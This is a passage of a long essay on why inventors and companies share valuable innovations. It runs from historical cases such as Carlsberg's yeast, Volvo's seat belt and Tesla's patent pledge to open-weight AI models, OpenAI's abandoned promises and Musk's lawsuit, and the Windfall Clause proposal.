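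Bessen and Nuvolari chose three episodes in which sharing is known to have occurred, so their cases can't show how often it happens under the same conditions. The theory also fits Cornwall only loosely. Cornish mines produced about two-thirds of the world's copper until 1830, so it is doubtful that less efficient mines elsewhere determined the price. Still, unlike generosity, the theory explains why the same industry shared its inventions in one decade and patented them in the next.

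### Yeast, seat belts and electric cars

In 1883 Emil Christian Hansen, a scientist at the Carlsberg brewery's laboratory in Copenhagen, found a way to grow brewing yeast from a single cell. Wild yeasts often got into the brew and spoiled it, and a pure culture prevented this. The brewery's owner, J. C. Jacobsen, had founded the laboratory on the condition that it publish its results. Carlsberg published the method and gave the yeast to other brewers for free.

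Carlsberg may have been able to patent the yeast in some countries, since Louis Pasteur had obtained an American patent in 1873 that covered yeast free from germs. Secrecy would have been difficult, because anyone who left the brewery with a little live yeast could have grown more. Carlsberg also had little to fear from most of the recipients, since much beer was sold near where it was made. Jacobsen had himself brought yeast home from a Munich brewery in 1845. Sharing the yeast was generous but probably cost him little money, and he gave up much more when he left the brewery itself to a foundation.

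#### What Volvo waived

Volvo's three-point seat belt is the usual example of a company putting lives before profit. Nils Bohlin, who had previously designed ejector seats, developed the belt for Volvo, which began fitting it in 1959. Volvo says it opened the patent to all carmakers.

The legal form of Volvo's decision is less clear. A patent owner can abandon the patent, grant free licences, or decide not to sue, and Volvo's public accounts don't identify a document that did any of these things. Volvo evidently did not abandon its rights at once, because it obtained an American patent in 1962, three years after the belt went on sale. It most likely kept its patents and let other companies use them without paying. If so, it might have been able to withdraw that permission from manufacturers that had no written licence.

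Bohlin's patent also covered less than the popular story suggests. Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven had patented another three-point belt in the United States in 1955. Bohlin's improvement was a particular arrangement of the straps, anchored low beside the seat, so that the belt held the body well and the wearer could fasten it with one hand.

The royalties could still have been substantial. The American government required shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, and Americans bought roughly 115 million new cars between then and 1979, when Volvo's patent expired. A royalty of $1 per car would have brought in about $115 million, if courts had upheld the patent and no carmaker had found a way around it. But in 1959 few drivers wanted belts, and Volvo could not have known that governments would make them compulsory. Volvo also gained a reputation for safety that still helps sell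 its cars. It probably gave up some income, though nobody has shown how much it expected to lose.

#### The conditions in Tesla's pledge

In June 2014 Elon Musk announced that Tesla would not sue anyone who used its patents "in good faith". He argued that Tesla's real competition was the huge number of petrol cars leaving the world's factories, not other companies' few electric cars. This is close to Bessen and Nuvolari's theory. Petrol cars determined what buyers would pay, so another electric carmaker would take little from Tesla and might help bring more chargers, cheaper batteries and public acceptance.

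Tesla later published its legal terms, which are much stricter than the announcement. A company acts in good faith only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It has never asserted a patent or any other intellectual property right against Tesla.
- It has not asserted a patent against anyone else over electric-vehicle technology.
- It has not challenged a Tesla patent or helped others to do so.
- It has not sold a product that imitates the design or appearance of Tesla's.

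A large carmaker that relied on the pledge would therefore weaken its own patents throughout the electric-car business, and could not easily sue Tesla over a stolen trade secret. In effect, Tesla offered a truce in which both sides refrain from suing. Tesla describes the pledge as irrevocable and binding, but also says it is not a licence or a waiver of its patent claims, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise a competitor to negotiate a written licence.

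The expected benefit was mostly commercial. Tesla gained publicity and some protection against lawsuits. It benefited more directly from opening the design of its charging plug in 2022, because other carmakers adopted the plug and their customers began paying for electricity at Tesla's stations.

| Case | What the owner opened | What it still had to sell | Likely sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Web: CERN | Copyright in three programs | Nothing | Small |
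| The Web: Berners-Lee | A chance to found a company | Nothing | Large for one person |
| Cornish engines | Designs and test results | Metal; engineers' services | Little or none |
| Carlsberg's yeast | The method and live cultures | Beer | Small |
| Volvo's seat belt | Use of a patent without royalties | Cars | Uncertain, possibly large |
| Tesla's patents | Freedom from lawsuits, on conditions | Cars and charging | Little or none |

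### Why companies publish AI models

Most developers of open-weight models earn their money from other products. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it benefits from good free models whoever makes them. Alibaba and Amazon rent out computers, and a customer who downloads a free model needs somewhere to run it.

| Developer | Main business | Models with published weights | Models kept closed |
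|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertising | Llama, 2023–2025 | Muse Spark, 2026 |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Most Qwen models | Qwen3-Max, 2025 |
| Amazon | Online shopping and cloud computing | Ergo, 2026 | Nova |
| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron | None of comparable importance |
| Mistral | AI services for companies | Large 3, 2025 | Medium 3, 2025 |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and access to models | gpt-oss, 2025 | Its strongest models |

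A company that is behind has a further reason to publish. Few customers would pay much for the second-best model, so keeping it exclusive earns little, while a free release can win users and hurt the leader. Publishing also helps Chinese developers reach foreign customers who don't want to send data to China, because those customers can run a downloaded model on their own machines. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that could work through problems step by step, under a licence that let anyone use it commercially or train other models on its output. The release made DeepSeek famous around the world within days.

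DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given other reasons for openness in a 2024 interview. He said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage against a disruptive technology, and that publishing is more a matter of culture than of business, because it earns respect and attracts talented people. His explanation is at least plausible, since DeepSeek had no outside investors pressing for revenue and belonged to a hedge fund he had co-founded.

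Meta was the best-known American supporter of open models, and it is also the clearest example of a company withdrawing that support. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter arguing for open AI. He wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, and that it wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones. Meta's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which kept the models from its largest rivals. In an interview that April, Zuckerberg had said that Meta would publish even a model that cost $10 billion, as long as doing so helped Meta.

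A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new AI laboratory, without publishing the weights, though it hoped to open later versions. His stated concern was safety. But Meta's capital spending had reached about $72 billion in 2025, mostly for AI, and its last Llama models had disappointed many developers while Chinese companies were overtaking it. Because openness was costing Meta more and bringing in less, the rule would have predicted the change without any reference to safety.

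Other companies have moved both toward and away from openness. Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but kept its largest one closed in 2025. Mistral, a French company, sold Medium 3 as a closed model in May 2025, then published Large 3, a bigger model, in December. Despite its early promise of openness, OpenAI had kept the weights of its main language models private since 2019, but it released the weights of two smaller models in August 2025.

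These decisions suggest that companies publish models when they gain more from adoption than from exclusivity. AGI would probably make exclusivity more profitable, because a company far ahead of its rivals could charge for nearly everything its model did, and would give up the most by publishing. Bessen and Nuvolari's theory supports the same conclusion. Human labour still sets the price of much of the work that AI can do, and a shortage of chips limits how much any developer can sell. If AI replaced people in most jobs and chips became plentiful, AI companies would compete mainly with one another, and a secret improvement would be worth more. The recent supply of free models is therefore weak evidence that the first company to build AGI would share it.

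### Keeping the model and sharing the income

A developer can also have a good reason not to publish a model's weights. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and correct faults. It can do none of this with a copy that somebody has downloaded, and it can't recall the copy. In 2023 researchers removed most of the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. This did little harm, because the model could provide little dangerous information. If a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the damage would depend on what the most malicious of its millions of users did with it.

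A developer can give away its profits without releasing its model to people who might misuse it. Toronto's insulin patents similarly allowed control over quality without providing the discoverers with income. An AI company that kept its weights secret and distributed most of its profits would be less open than Meta was in 2024 but would have given up far more money.

Supporters of openness reply that the danger has to be compared with what people can already do. If a search engine or an older free model gives the same help, publishing a new model adds little risk. OpenAI applied this test to its open models in 2025. Its staff trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, and concluded that it remained below the company's threshold for serious risk and was only slightly more capable than existing open models. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it published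 its method.

Developers can also make open models safer before releasing them. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model trained without texts on dangerous biology still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training designed to teach it. However, the model could still use such information if somebody included it in a prompt. The method is therefore a promising way to limit what a model knows, but it would do less to restrain a model that could work out the missing information.

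Openness is also worth more than the price of a subscription. Outside researchers can examine an open model for hidden faults, hospitals can use one without sending patients' records to another company, and nobody can take it away. Sharing profits provides none of these benefits and leaves the developer in control, which is a serious objection if the developer is a private company with a lead in AGI. Such a company could reduce its donations later, whereas Meta cannot take back the Llama models that people have already downloaded.

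Keeping one model closed also achieves little if another company soon publishes an equivalent, and open models are only months behind closed ones. Those months still give software companies some useful time to fix weaknesses that the new models can find. But a developer can't rely on secrecy alone for long unless its competitors, including those in China, are equally cautious.

The case for publishing a model is good when its worst uses would add little to existing dangers, as has probably been true of most open models so far. It is much weaker for a model that could help kill thousands of people, because a mistake could not be undone. AGI might well be such a model, so a refusal to publish it would not prove that its developer was greedy. But safety is also a convenient argument for a company that wants to protect its profits, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the two motives apart.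 They could learn more from what the company does with the money, since giving away profits doesn't make a model easier to misuse.

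## Promises made before the value was known

In 2015, seven years before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI announced that it would share any patents with the world. This was an advance commitment, a promise to share a gain that is made before anyone knows who will receive the gain or how large it will be. Such promises are harder to keep than to make, because the promiser has much more to give up once the gain arrives.

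### The cost of an early promise

Suppose the founder of a new company has one chance in a thousand of earning $10 billion and promises to give away half. On average, the promise costs the founder $5 million. It probably feels cheaper, because the founder will most likely have nothing to give. If the company succeeds, keeping the promise costs $5 billion, a thousand times as much. In general, if the chance of success is p, the cost after success is 1/p times the average cost at the start.

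A company that promises to serve the public can attract donors, idealistic staff and friendly press coverage early, when it needs them most. By the time it has to pay, it has already had most of those benefits, and its reputation is the main reason left to keep the promise. Investors and employees who arrived later never made the promise, and their shares would be worth more without it.

An early promise is therefore weak evidence of what its maker will do later. Marie and Pierre Curie also gave up most of their rights before radium had a market, but they did so by publishing, which they could not undo. A company that makes a pledge to give that it can lawfully withdraw postpones the difficult decision. This is one reason O'Keefe and colleagues wanted AI companies to sign a binding contract, the Windfall Clause, before any of them became extremely profitable.

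People can break a promise for reasons other than greed. Those who make promises early know little about future costs and competitors, and they may later find that a promise is impossible to keep or that another arrangement would do more good. One way to judge whether greed was the motive is to ask who gained from the change. If the promise was merely impractical, its replacement should leave the public about as well off as before.

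### Streptomycin

The drug company Merck gave up an exclusive right after learning that it was valuable, so its case doesn't fit the argument about timing very well. In 1939 Merck had agreed to support Selman Waksman, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, in his search for antibiotics in soil microbes. In return it would get exclusive rights to what he found, for which it would pay Rutgers a small royalty. Nobody knew then whether he would find anything useful.

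In October 1943 Albert Schatz, a 23-year-old graduate student in Waksman's laboratory, isolated streptomycin. By 1945 doctors at the Mayo Clinic had good evidence that it worked against tuberculosis, which penicillin could not treat. Waksman asked Merck to give up its exclusive rights, since one company might not make enough of the drug and the public would resent a monopoly on it. Merck agreed in 1946. The rights went to a foundation connected with Rutgers, and the foundation licensed other manufacturers as well.

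Merck had a valid contract and knew that the drug could save many lives, so the case passes the first two tests. Merck was also free to refuse, though refusing would have brought it bad publicity. The fourth test is harder to judge because Merck kept a licence, kept its lead in production and went on selling streptomycin. It did make a sacrifice, but a smaller one than the drug's later importance suggests, because streptomycin could damage patients' hearing, bacteria became resistant to it, and other laboratories were already searching the soil for something better.

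Competition among the licensees soon brought the price down. The economic historian Peter Temin argued in 1979 that drug companies learned from this. They kept exclusive control of the next important antibiotics, such as Lederle's Aureomycin and Pfizer's Terramycin, and prices stayed stable for years. If he is right, Merck's decision made other companies less willing to do the same.

#### Schatz's lawsuit

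Waksman and Schatz transferred their streptomycin rights to the Rutgers foundation for a dollar each, the same price the discoverers of insulin had accepted. Schatz later said he had understood that neither of them would profit. But Waksman had a separate agreement under which the foundation paid him 20% of its royalties, and he had received about $350,000 by the time Schatz sued in March 1950.

They settled that December. Schatz received 3% of the royalties, $120,000 for his foreign rights, and legal recognition as a co-discoverer. Waksman's share fell to 10%, and the remaining 7% went to others who had worked in the laboratory. Waksman later gave half of his royalties to a foundation for microbiology. He alone received the 1952 Nobel Prize.

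Schatz's choice was less free than Banting's, because he was a student whose career depended on Waksman. He also seems to have given up the money on the understanding that Waksman was doing the same, and he sued when he learned otherwise. The three inventors in Toronto had all signed the same document on the same terms. People may be more willing to keep a promise to give up money when they can see that nobody else is collecting it.

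### Two promises for the length of a pandemic

In 2020 two vaccine makers made promises that would at least partly expire when the COVID-19 pandemic ended. One of them, AstraZeneca, had an exclusive licence to a vaccine from the University of Oxford, which had said weeks before granting it that it preferred non-exclusive, royalty-free licences. Before large trials had shown whether the vaccine worked, AstraZeneca promised to sell it without profit during the pandemic, and permanently in poorer countries.

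AstraZeneca largely kept this promise. Its contract with a Brazilian manufacturer, which the *Financial Times* obtained, let it treat the pandemic as over from July 2021, but it waited until November to announce that new orders would bring a modest profit. However, the World Health Organization did not end its global emergency declaration until May 2023.

The vaccine brought in about $4 billion in 2021. A 25% markup on the same sales would have added about $1 billion, so the company gave up a substantial sum. But the vaccine accounted for only about a tenth of its revenue, and its other drugs were profitable. The company had also written the promise into contracts with governments, which had an interest in enforcing it.

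Moderna had much more at stake. It had never sold a product when it announced, in October 2020, that it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers while the pandemic continued. Its trial results came out the next month, and in 2021 it sold almost $18 billion worth of vaccine. In March 2022 Moderna narrowed the pledge. It said it would never enforce the patents in 92 poorer countries, but it expected companies elsewhere to respect them. That August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech, the makers of the best-selling vaccine.

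Moderna says in its defence that vaccine was no longer scarce by then, and that it asked for no damages for sales before March 8, 2022. It may have given up a large sum, since a 5% royalty on Pfizer's 2021 vaccine revenue of about $37 billion would have been more than $1.8 billion. But Moderna might not have been able to collect it. An American patent tribunal rejected two of the company's three patents in March 2025, though a German court found in the same month that Pfizer and BioNTech had infringed a European one.

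Moderna's pledge was also easy to withdraw. In 2024 an English judge ruled that it gave Pfizer and BioNTech no protection for what they did after March 7, 2022, although the WHO's emergency lasted another fourteen months. Both AstraZeneca and Moderna had limited their promises to the "pandemic," a word they could interpret for themselves.

A promise that depends on the arrival of AGI would have the same weakness. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and in October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any announcement that it had. Microsoft could insist on this because it was a party to the contract, but members of the public relying on a company's press release could not.

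### OpenAI's promises

#### Openness

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory. In their December 2015 announcement, they encouraged researchers to publish their work and said that "our patents (if any) will be shared with the world." Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, write that Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion so that the laboratory could work free of commercial pressure. OpenAI has said it received only about $130 million of this in donations.

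The founders privately held a narrower view of openness. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk and others that it would make sense to be less open as they came closer to building AI, and that everyone should share the benefits but not necessarily the science. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published these emails in 2024 to defend itself against Musk. They are good evidence that money was not the only reason OpenAI became secretive, because there was no money to be made in 2016. They also show that the founders let the public believe in a broader promise than they meant to keep.

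OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model, in stages during 2019, citing the danger of misuse. It sold access to the next model, GPT-3, but did not release the weights. The company later obtained patents and said it would use them only defensively, which falls short of sharing them. But it gave up the more important part of its 2015 promise by keeping its methods and weights secret, since these were always worth more than the patents.

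#### The limit on investors' returns

By 2017 the founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money, explaining that it would have to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff.

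The subsidiary capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said it expected to set lower caps for later investors. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and more than $13 billion over time.

This promise was more serious than the one about openness because OpenAI had put it in its contracts with investors. In 2019 it gave up little expected profit, since very few investments return 100 times their cost. The public was supposed to benefit but was not a party to those contracts, so OpenAI and its investors could renegotiate them without its consent. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the limits would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate a limit grows sixfold in ten years and 38-fold in twenty.

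#### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI needed more and more capital, and its investors began to ask for ordinary shares. Those who bought in October 2024 could demand their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could cut its planned investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer control the business. Former employees and charities objected, and questions from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, led OpenAI to change the plan. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. According to a later court filing by OpenAI (2026), Musk had told a federal court that OpenAI might never get the two attorneys general's approval.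 The judge refused to intervene, and neither attorney general opposed the final version.

The restructuring took effect in October 2025 and removed the limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of a new public benefit corporation. Microsoft received 27%, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47%. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors, and it will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

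Altman had justified this in a letter to employees that May, writing that the limit made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, since competition would probably keep any one company's profits below the limit. But if investors had been sure of that, they would have had little reason to want the limit removed. Some may have wanted ordinary shares they could sell on a stock exchange. Others presumably thought there was some chance of a windfall and wanted their part of it.

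#### What the foundation has and what it gives

The foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing that the *New York Times* obtained. It had started the year with about $14 million. About $140.2 billion of the year-end total was equity in the corporation, and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. The newspaper's report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), ranks the foundation first among American charities by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

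The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of its holdings at the end of the year. That percentage is a little unfair to the foundation, because it had held the new shares for only two months and had no large staff to choose recipients. Almost all of the money went to 208 community organisations in a single round of grants, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026). The foundation has since given another $9.5 million through the same fund and committed $50 million more for 2026.

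The foundation's larger promises are newer. When it received its stake, it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which means preparing for the dangers of AI. In March, its chair wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, partly towards that commitment. It appears to be on schedule. In early December, the Chinese news outlet TMTPost reported on the tax filing in *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, stating that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out hundreds of millions.

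At $1 billion a year, the foundation would need 25 years to meet the $25 billion commitment. A private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). For the OpenAI Foundation, that would be over $8 billion, but it is not legally a private foundation, so the rule does not apply. Most of its wealth is also in shares that have no public market yet. OpenAI plans to list them in 2027, after which a lack of cash will be a less convincing reason for giving slowly.

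### Musk's attempt to enforce the founding promise

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in federal court in August 2024. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust by taking money given for a public purpose and using it for private gain. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and was selling the Picassos. Musk also sued Microsoft, which he accused of aiding the breach.

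The trial was held in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit business and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to the foundation. One of his experts attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Musk's lawyers also questioned Brockman about an old journal entry. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out.

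OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit subsidiary as long as he could control it, and that he sued only after starting a competitor, xAI. They argued in closing that Musk had attached no restrictions to his donations and that OpenAI's leaders had never committed to keeping the business a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

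On May 18, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue, so he could not bring claims over anything he had known about before August 2021 (Fortune, 2026). Musk argued that the breach was not complete until 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion and, by his account, the limits on profit disappeared. OpenAI pointed out that it had set up the for-profit subsidiary openly in 2019. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

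Musk said he would appeal and called the verdict a "calendar technicality", as The Decoder (2026) reported. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict was substantive because Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

Even so, the case shows how hard advance commitments are to enforce. In 2019 a donor who objected to the new subsidiary could still have sued, but OpenAI had no important product and a court might have questioned what harm the subsidiary had done. By 2024 the harm, if there was any, was easy to measure in billions of dollars, but the deadline for suing had passed. Companies usually abandon a promise like this in several steps, and a donor who waits to see the result may lose the right to sue.

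Murray and Andhov conclude that private individuals are an unreliable means of holding nonprofits to their purposes. Most members of the public could not have sued at all. The two attorneys general had both the authority and the bargaining power that Musk lacked, and they did more than he did to shape the result. But they negotiated with OpenAI in private and had to weigh the original promise against the risk of damaging a large employer and taxpayer. (California's attorney general had also declined to join Musk's lawsuit.)

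### A broken promise or a good exchange?

Critics can point out that each change helped OpenAI raise money and reduced what it owed the public. OpenAI promised openness and a limit on profit before it had anything to hide or any profit, and dropped both promises as they became expensive to keep. Under the 2019 arrangement, the nonprofit was entitled to everything above the limit. Now investors and employees will receive about three-quarters of any profit the company distributes, however large it becomes.

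OpenAI's defenders argue that a nonprofit with no capital would never have built anything worth sharing, because donations could not have bought enough computing power and investors could choose competitors that offered unlimited returns. In their view, OpenAI exchanged a doubtful claim on distant profits for shares that are valuable now. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, told the jury that the foundation was "probably the best-resourced non-profit in the world", with roughly $200 billion in assets.

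The rise from $14 million to $167 billion exaggerates how much the foundation gained. Before the restructuring, it already controlled the business and had a right to all profits above the limit. The $14 million was only what it had on hand, so the right comparison is between its old claim on profits and its new shares.

The result depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose that, under the old arrangement, investors and employees could have received $1 trillion in total before the nonprofit received anything. (The figure is illustrative because OpenAI never published the real one.) The new arrangement gives the foundation 26% from the first dollar.

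| Total profits OpenAI ever distributes | Nonprofit's part under the old limit | Foundation's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The foundation is better off with its shares than with its old claim if OpenAI becomes one of the most profitable companies in history, but much worse off if OpenAI earns a windfall. At the $1.18 trillion marker, profits would total $20 trillion in about seventeen years. Even a small chance of that can make the old claim worth more on average. With a 1% chance of $20 trillion and a 99% chance of $500 billion, the old claim would be worth $190 billion and the shares about $181 billion.

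These figures favor the old limit because they assume that OpenAI would have raised just as much money with it in place, and that it would have stayed at $1 trillion. If the limit had risen by 20% a year, investors could have taken more than $6 trillion after ten years, and the nonprofit might have waited a very long time for its first payment. The table also overstates the foundation's stake, because the 26% figure leaves out dilution from sales of new shares, which has probably already reduced the stake to less than 23%. But it also omits the foundation's rights to extra shares, which would help the foundation most after a very large rise in the share price.

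For a charity that wants to fund medical research in the next few years, the exchange was probably a good one. OpenAI also needed the capital, as its losses since then confirm. But the limit was meant to decide who would benefit if AGI made OpenAI extraordinarily profitable, and in that case investors gained far more from its removal than the public did. Judged by who gained, this looks more like a promise dropped because the stakes rose than one dropped because it was impractical.

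OpenAI also gave up the limit before it had made any profit. Investors pay for shares according to what they expect a company to earn later, so a limit on distant profits can make it harder to raise money many years before the company reaches that limit. A promise can therefore become costly before the gain arrives, contrary to the simple argument about timing. Any AI developer that relies on outside capital will bear this cost early, unless its investors agreed to the terms before they bought.

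## The Windfall Clause: a binding promise to give away extreme profits

OpenAI could drop its limit on investors' returns because the public, which was supposed to benefit, was not a party to the contract. The Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, would give someone outside the company the right to sue. A company would voluntarily sign a legally binding contract to pay an independent body, called the distributor, a growing share of any extreme profits. The proposal is mainly for private companies, because they lead AI development.

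### What a company would owe

O'Keefe and colleagues illustrated the idea with rates that work like income tax brackets. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of it, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on profits above 10%. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so a company always keeps more by earning more.

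Suppose a company's profit before tax is 2% of world output. With output at its 2025 level of $118.35 trillion, that is about $2.37 trillion. The company would owe:

- nothing on the first $118 billion
- 1% of the next $1,065 billion, or $10.7 billion
- 20% of the remaining $1,184 billion, or $236.7 billion

The total is $247 billion, or 10.5% of the profit. Divided equally among the world's population, it would come to about $30 per person.

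| Yearly profit | Share of world output | Payment | Share of profit given away |
|---|---|---|---|
| $118 billion | 0.1% | Nothing | 0% |
| $1.18 trillion | 1% | $10.7 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.37 trillion | 2% | $247 billion | 10.5% |
| $5.92 trillion | 5% | $957 billion | 16.2% |
| $11.8 trillion | 10% | $2.14 trillion | 18.1% |

A company that had just reached the windfall marker would therefore give away less than 1% of its profit, about the share that large American companies already donate. The early payments are deliberately low. They let the distributor practise while little is at stake, and they make it hard for a company that has paid for years to argue that it never meant to be bound.

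In 2020 Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was the only company profitable enough to owe anything under the clause. Alphabet, which owns Google, made about $132 billion after tax in 2025, so it would now owe a few hundred million dollars a year.

### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues mostly left open how the money would be distributed. They wanted the distributor to spend it effectively, account for its decisions and be acceptable to the public, while giving companies enough influence that they would still sign. Their suggestions include electing some of the decision-makers and letting individuals challenge the spending in court. They assumed the money should go to people around the world, but did not settle whether poorer countries should get more or get it sooner.

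One of their sketches, the Windfall Trust, comes close to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. They did not want to spend all the money this way, because some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, seem to do more good per dollar than giving people cash.

### Whether directors could agree to it

Delaware courts usually accept donations that may help a company in the long run, but require them to be reasonable in size. They have taken guidance from a federal tax rule that lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of their taxable income. In the only Delaware case on the question, the court approved a settlement that included a gift to a museum. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15–17%.

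Large payments under the clause would exceed the 10% guideline. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare the promise to share options. Investors valued Facebook at $100 million in 2005, and later that year the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion. That sum would have been absurd pay for running a small company, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

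O'Keefe and colleagues estimated the expected cost of signing in 2019 by imagining a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year for ever. After discounting for the delay and the low probability, they put the expected cost at $649 million. (They took 10% off for each year of delay. Dividing by 1.1 for each year, the more usual method, gives about $1.1 billion.) For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead, gave $447 million in cash that year.

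This argument is weaker now because investors take the possibility of a windfall more seriously. Suppose they think a company has a 5% chance of earning 2% of world output every year, and will otherwise earn nothing. If they want an 8% return, they will value the company at about $1.5 trillion, which is close to Anthropic's value in early December 2026. Signing the clause would reduce that value by about $155 billion. Directors of a public benefit corporation might still defend signing, but they could no longer call the cost small.

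If a shareholder sued only when the payments came due, the distributor would have a good defence. Courts are reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party, so O'Keefe and colleagues think a Delaware court would probably let the payments go ahead.

### The precedents

The closest precedent comes from Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, fearing criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The company made its offer after earning the money and under political pressure, so the case is poor evidence that companies will commit in advance.

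Google is a better example of a company keeping an early promise. Before going public in 2004, it said it would give about 1% of its equity and profits to charitable work, and it followed through the next year. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite Norway's oil fund, which holds more than $1 trillion for present and future citizens, and the Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs bind themselves to donate part of what they make from selling their shares. These examples show that the separate parts of the clause can work, but none involves a company binding itself to give up a large part of an extreme profit. Norway's government was saving public money, the entrepreneurs were giving away their own money, and Google promised only about 1%.

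### Could sharing the prize make AI safer?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, argue that the clause would also give companies less reason to neglect safety in order to win, because they would lose less by coming second.

The analysis starts from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which companies race to build a transformative AI. Each company chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows development, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster leaves every company with nothing.

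The model with the clause uses four other quantities:

- Enmity, e, is how bad a company considers a rival's victory, from 0 (as good as its own) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).
- Donation enmity, w, measures on the same scale how bad it considers giving the prize to the clause's beneficiaries.
- The pledged share, t, is the part of the prize that the winner must donate.
- The leader's advantage, D, is the difference in capability between the best company and the second best.

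Without a clause, the winner's payoff is s and a loser's is (1 − e)s. The second company can overtake the leader only by reducing its safety to just below s − D, which would give it a payoff of about s − D. It has no reason to do this as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − D, or equivalently, s is at most D/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D is larger than e.

With a clause, the winner's payoff becomes (1 − tw)s and a loser's becomes [(1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − w)]s. The same reasoning applies, except that a lower effective enmity replaces e:

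**effective enmity = e(1 − t) / (1 − tw)**

Suppose e = 0.8, w = 0.2 and D = 0.3. Without a clause, safety is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so disaster is more likely than not. If the companies pledge half of the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.8 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.444, and safety rises to 0.675. The winner's payoff is then 0.9 × 0.675, or about 0.61.

| Pledged share (t) | Effective enmity | Safety | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
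|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
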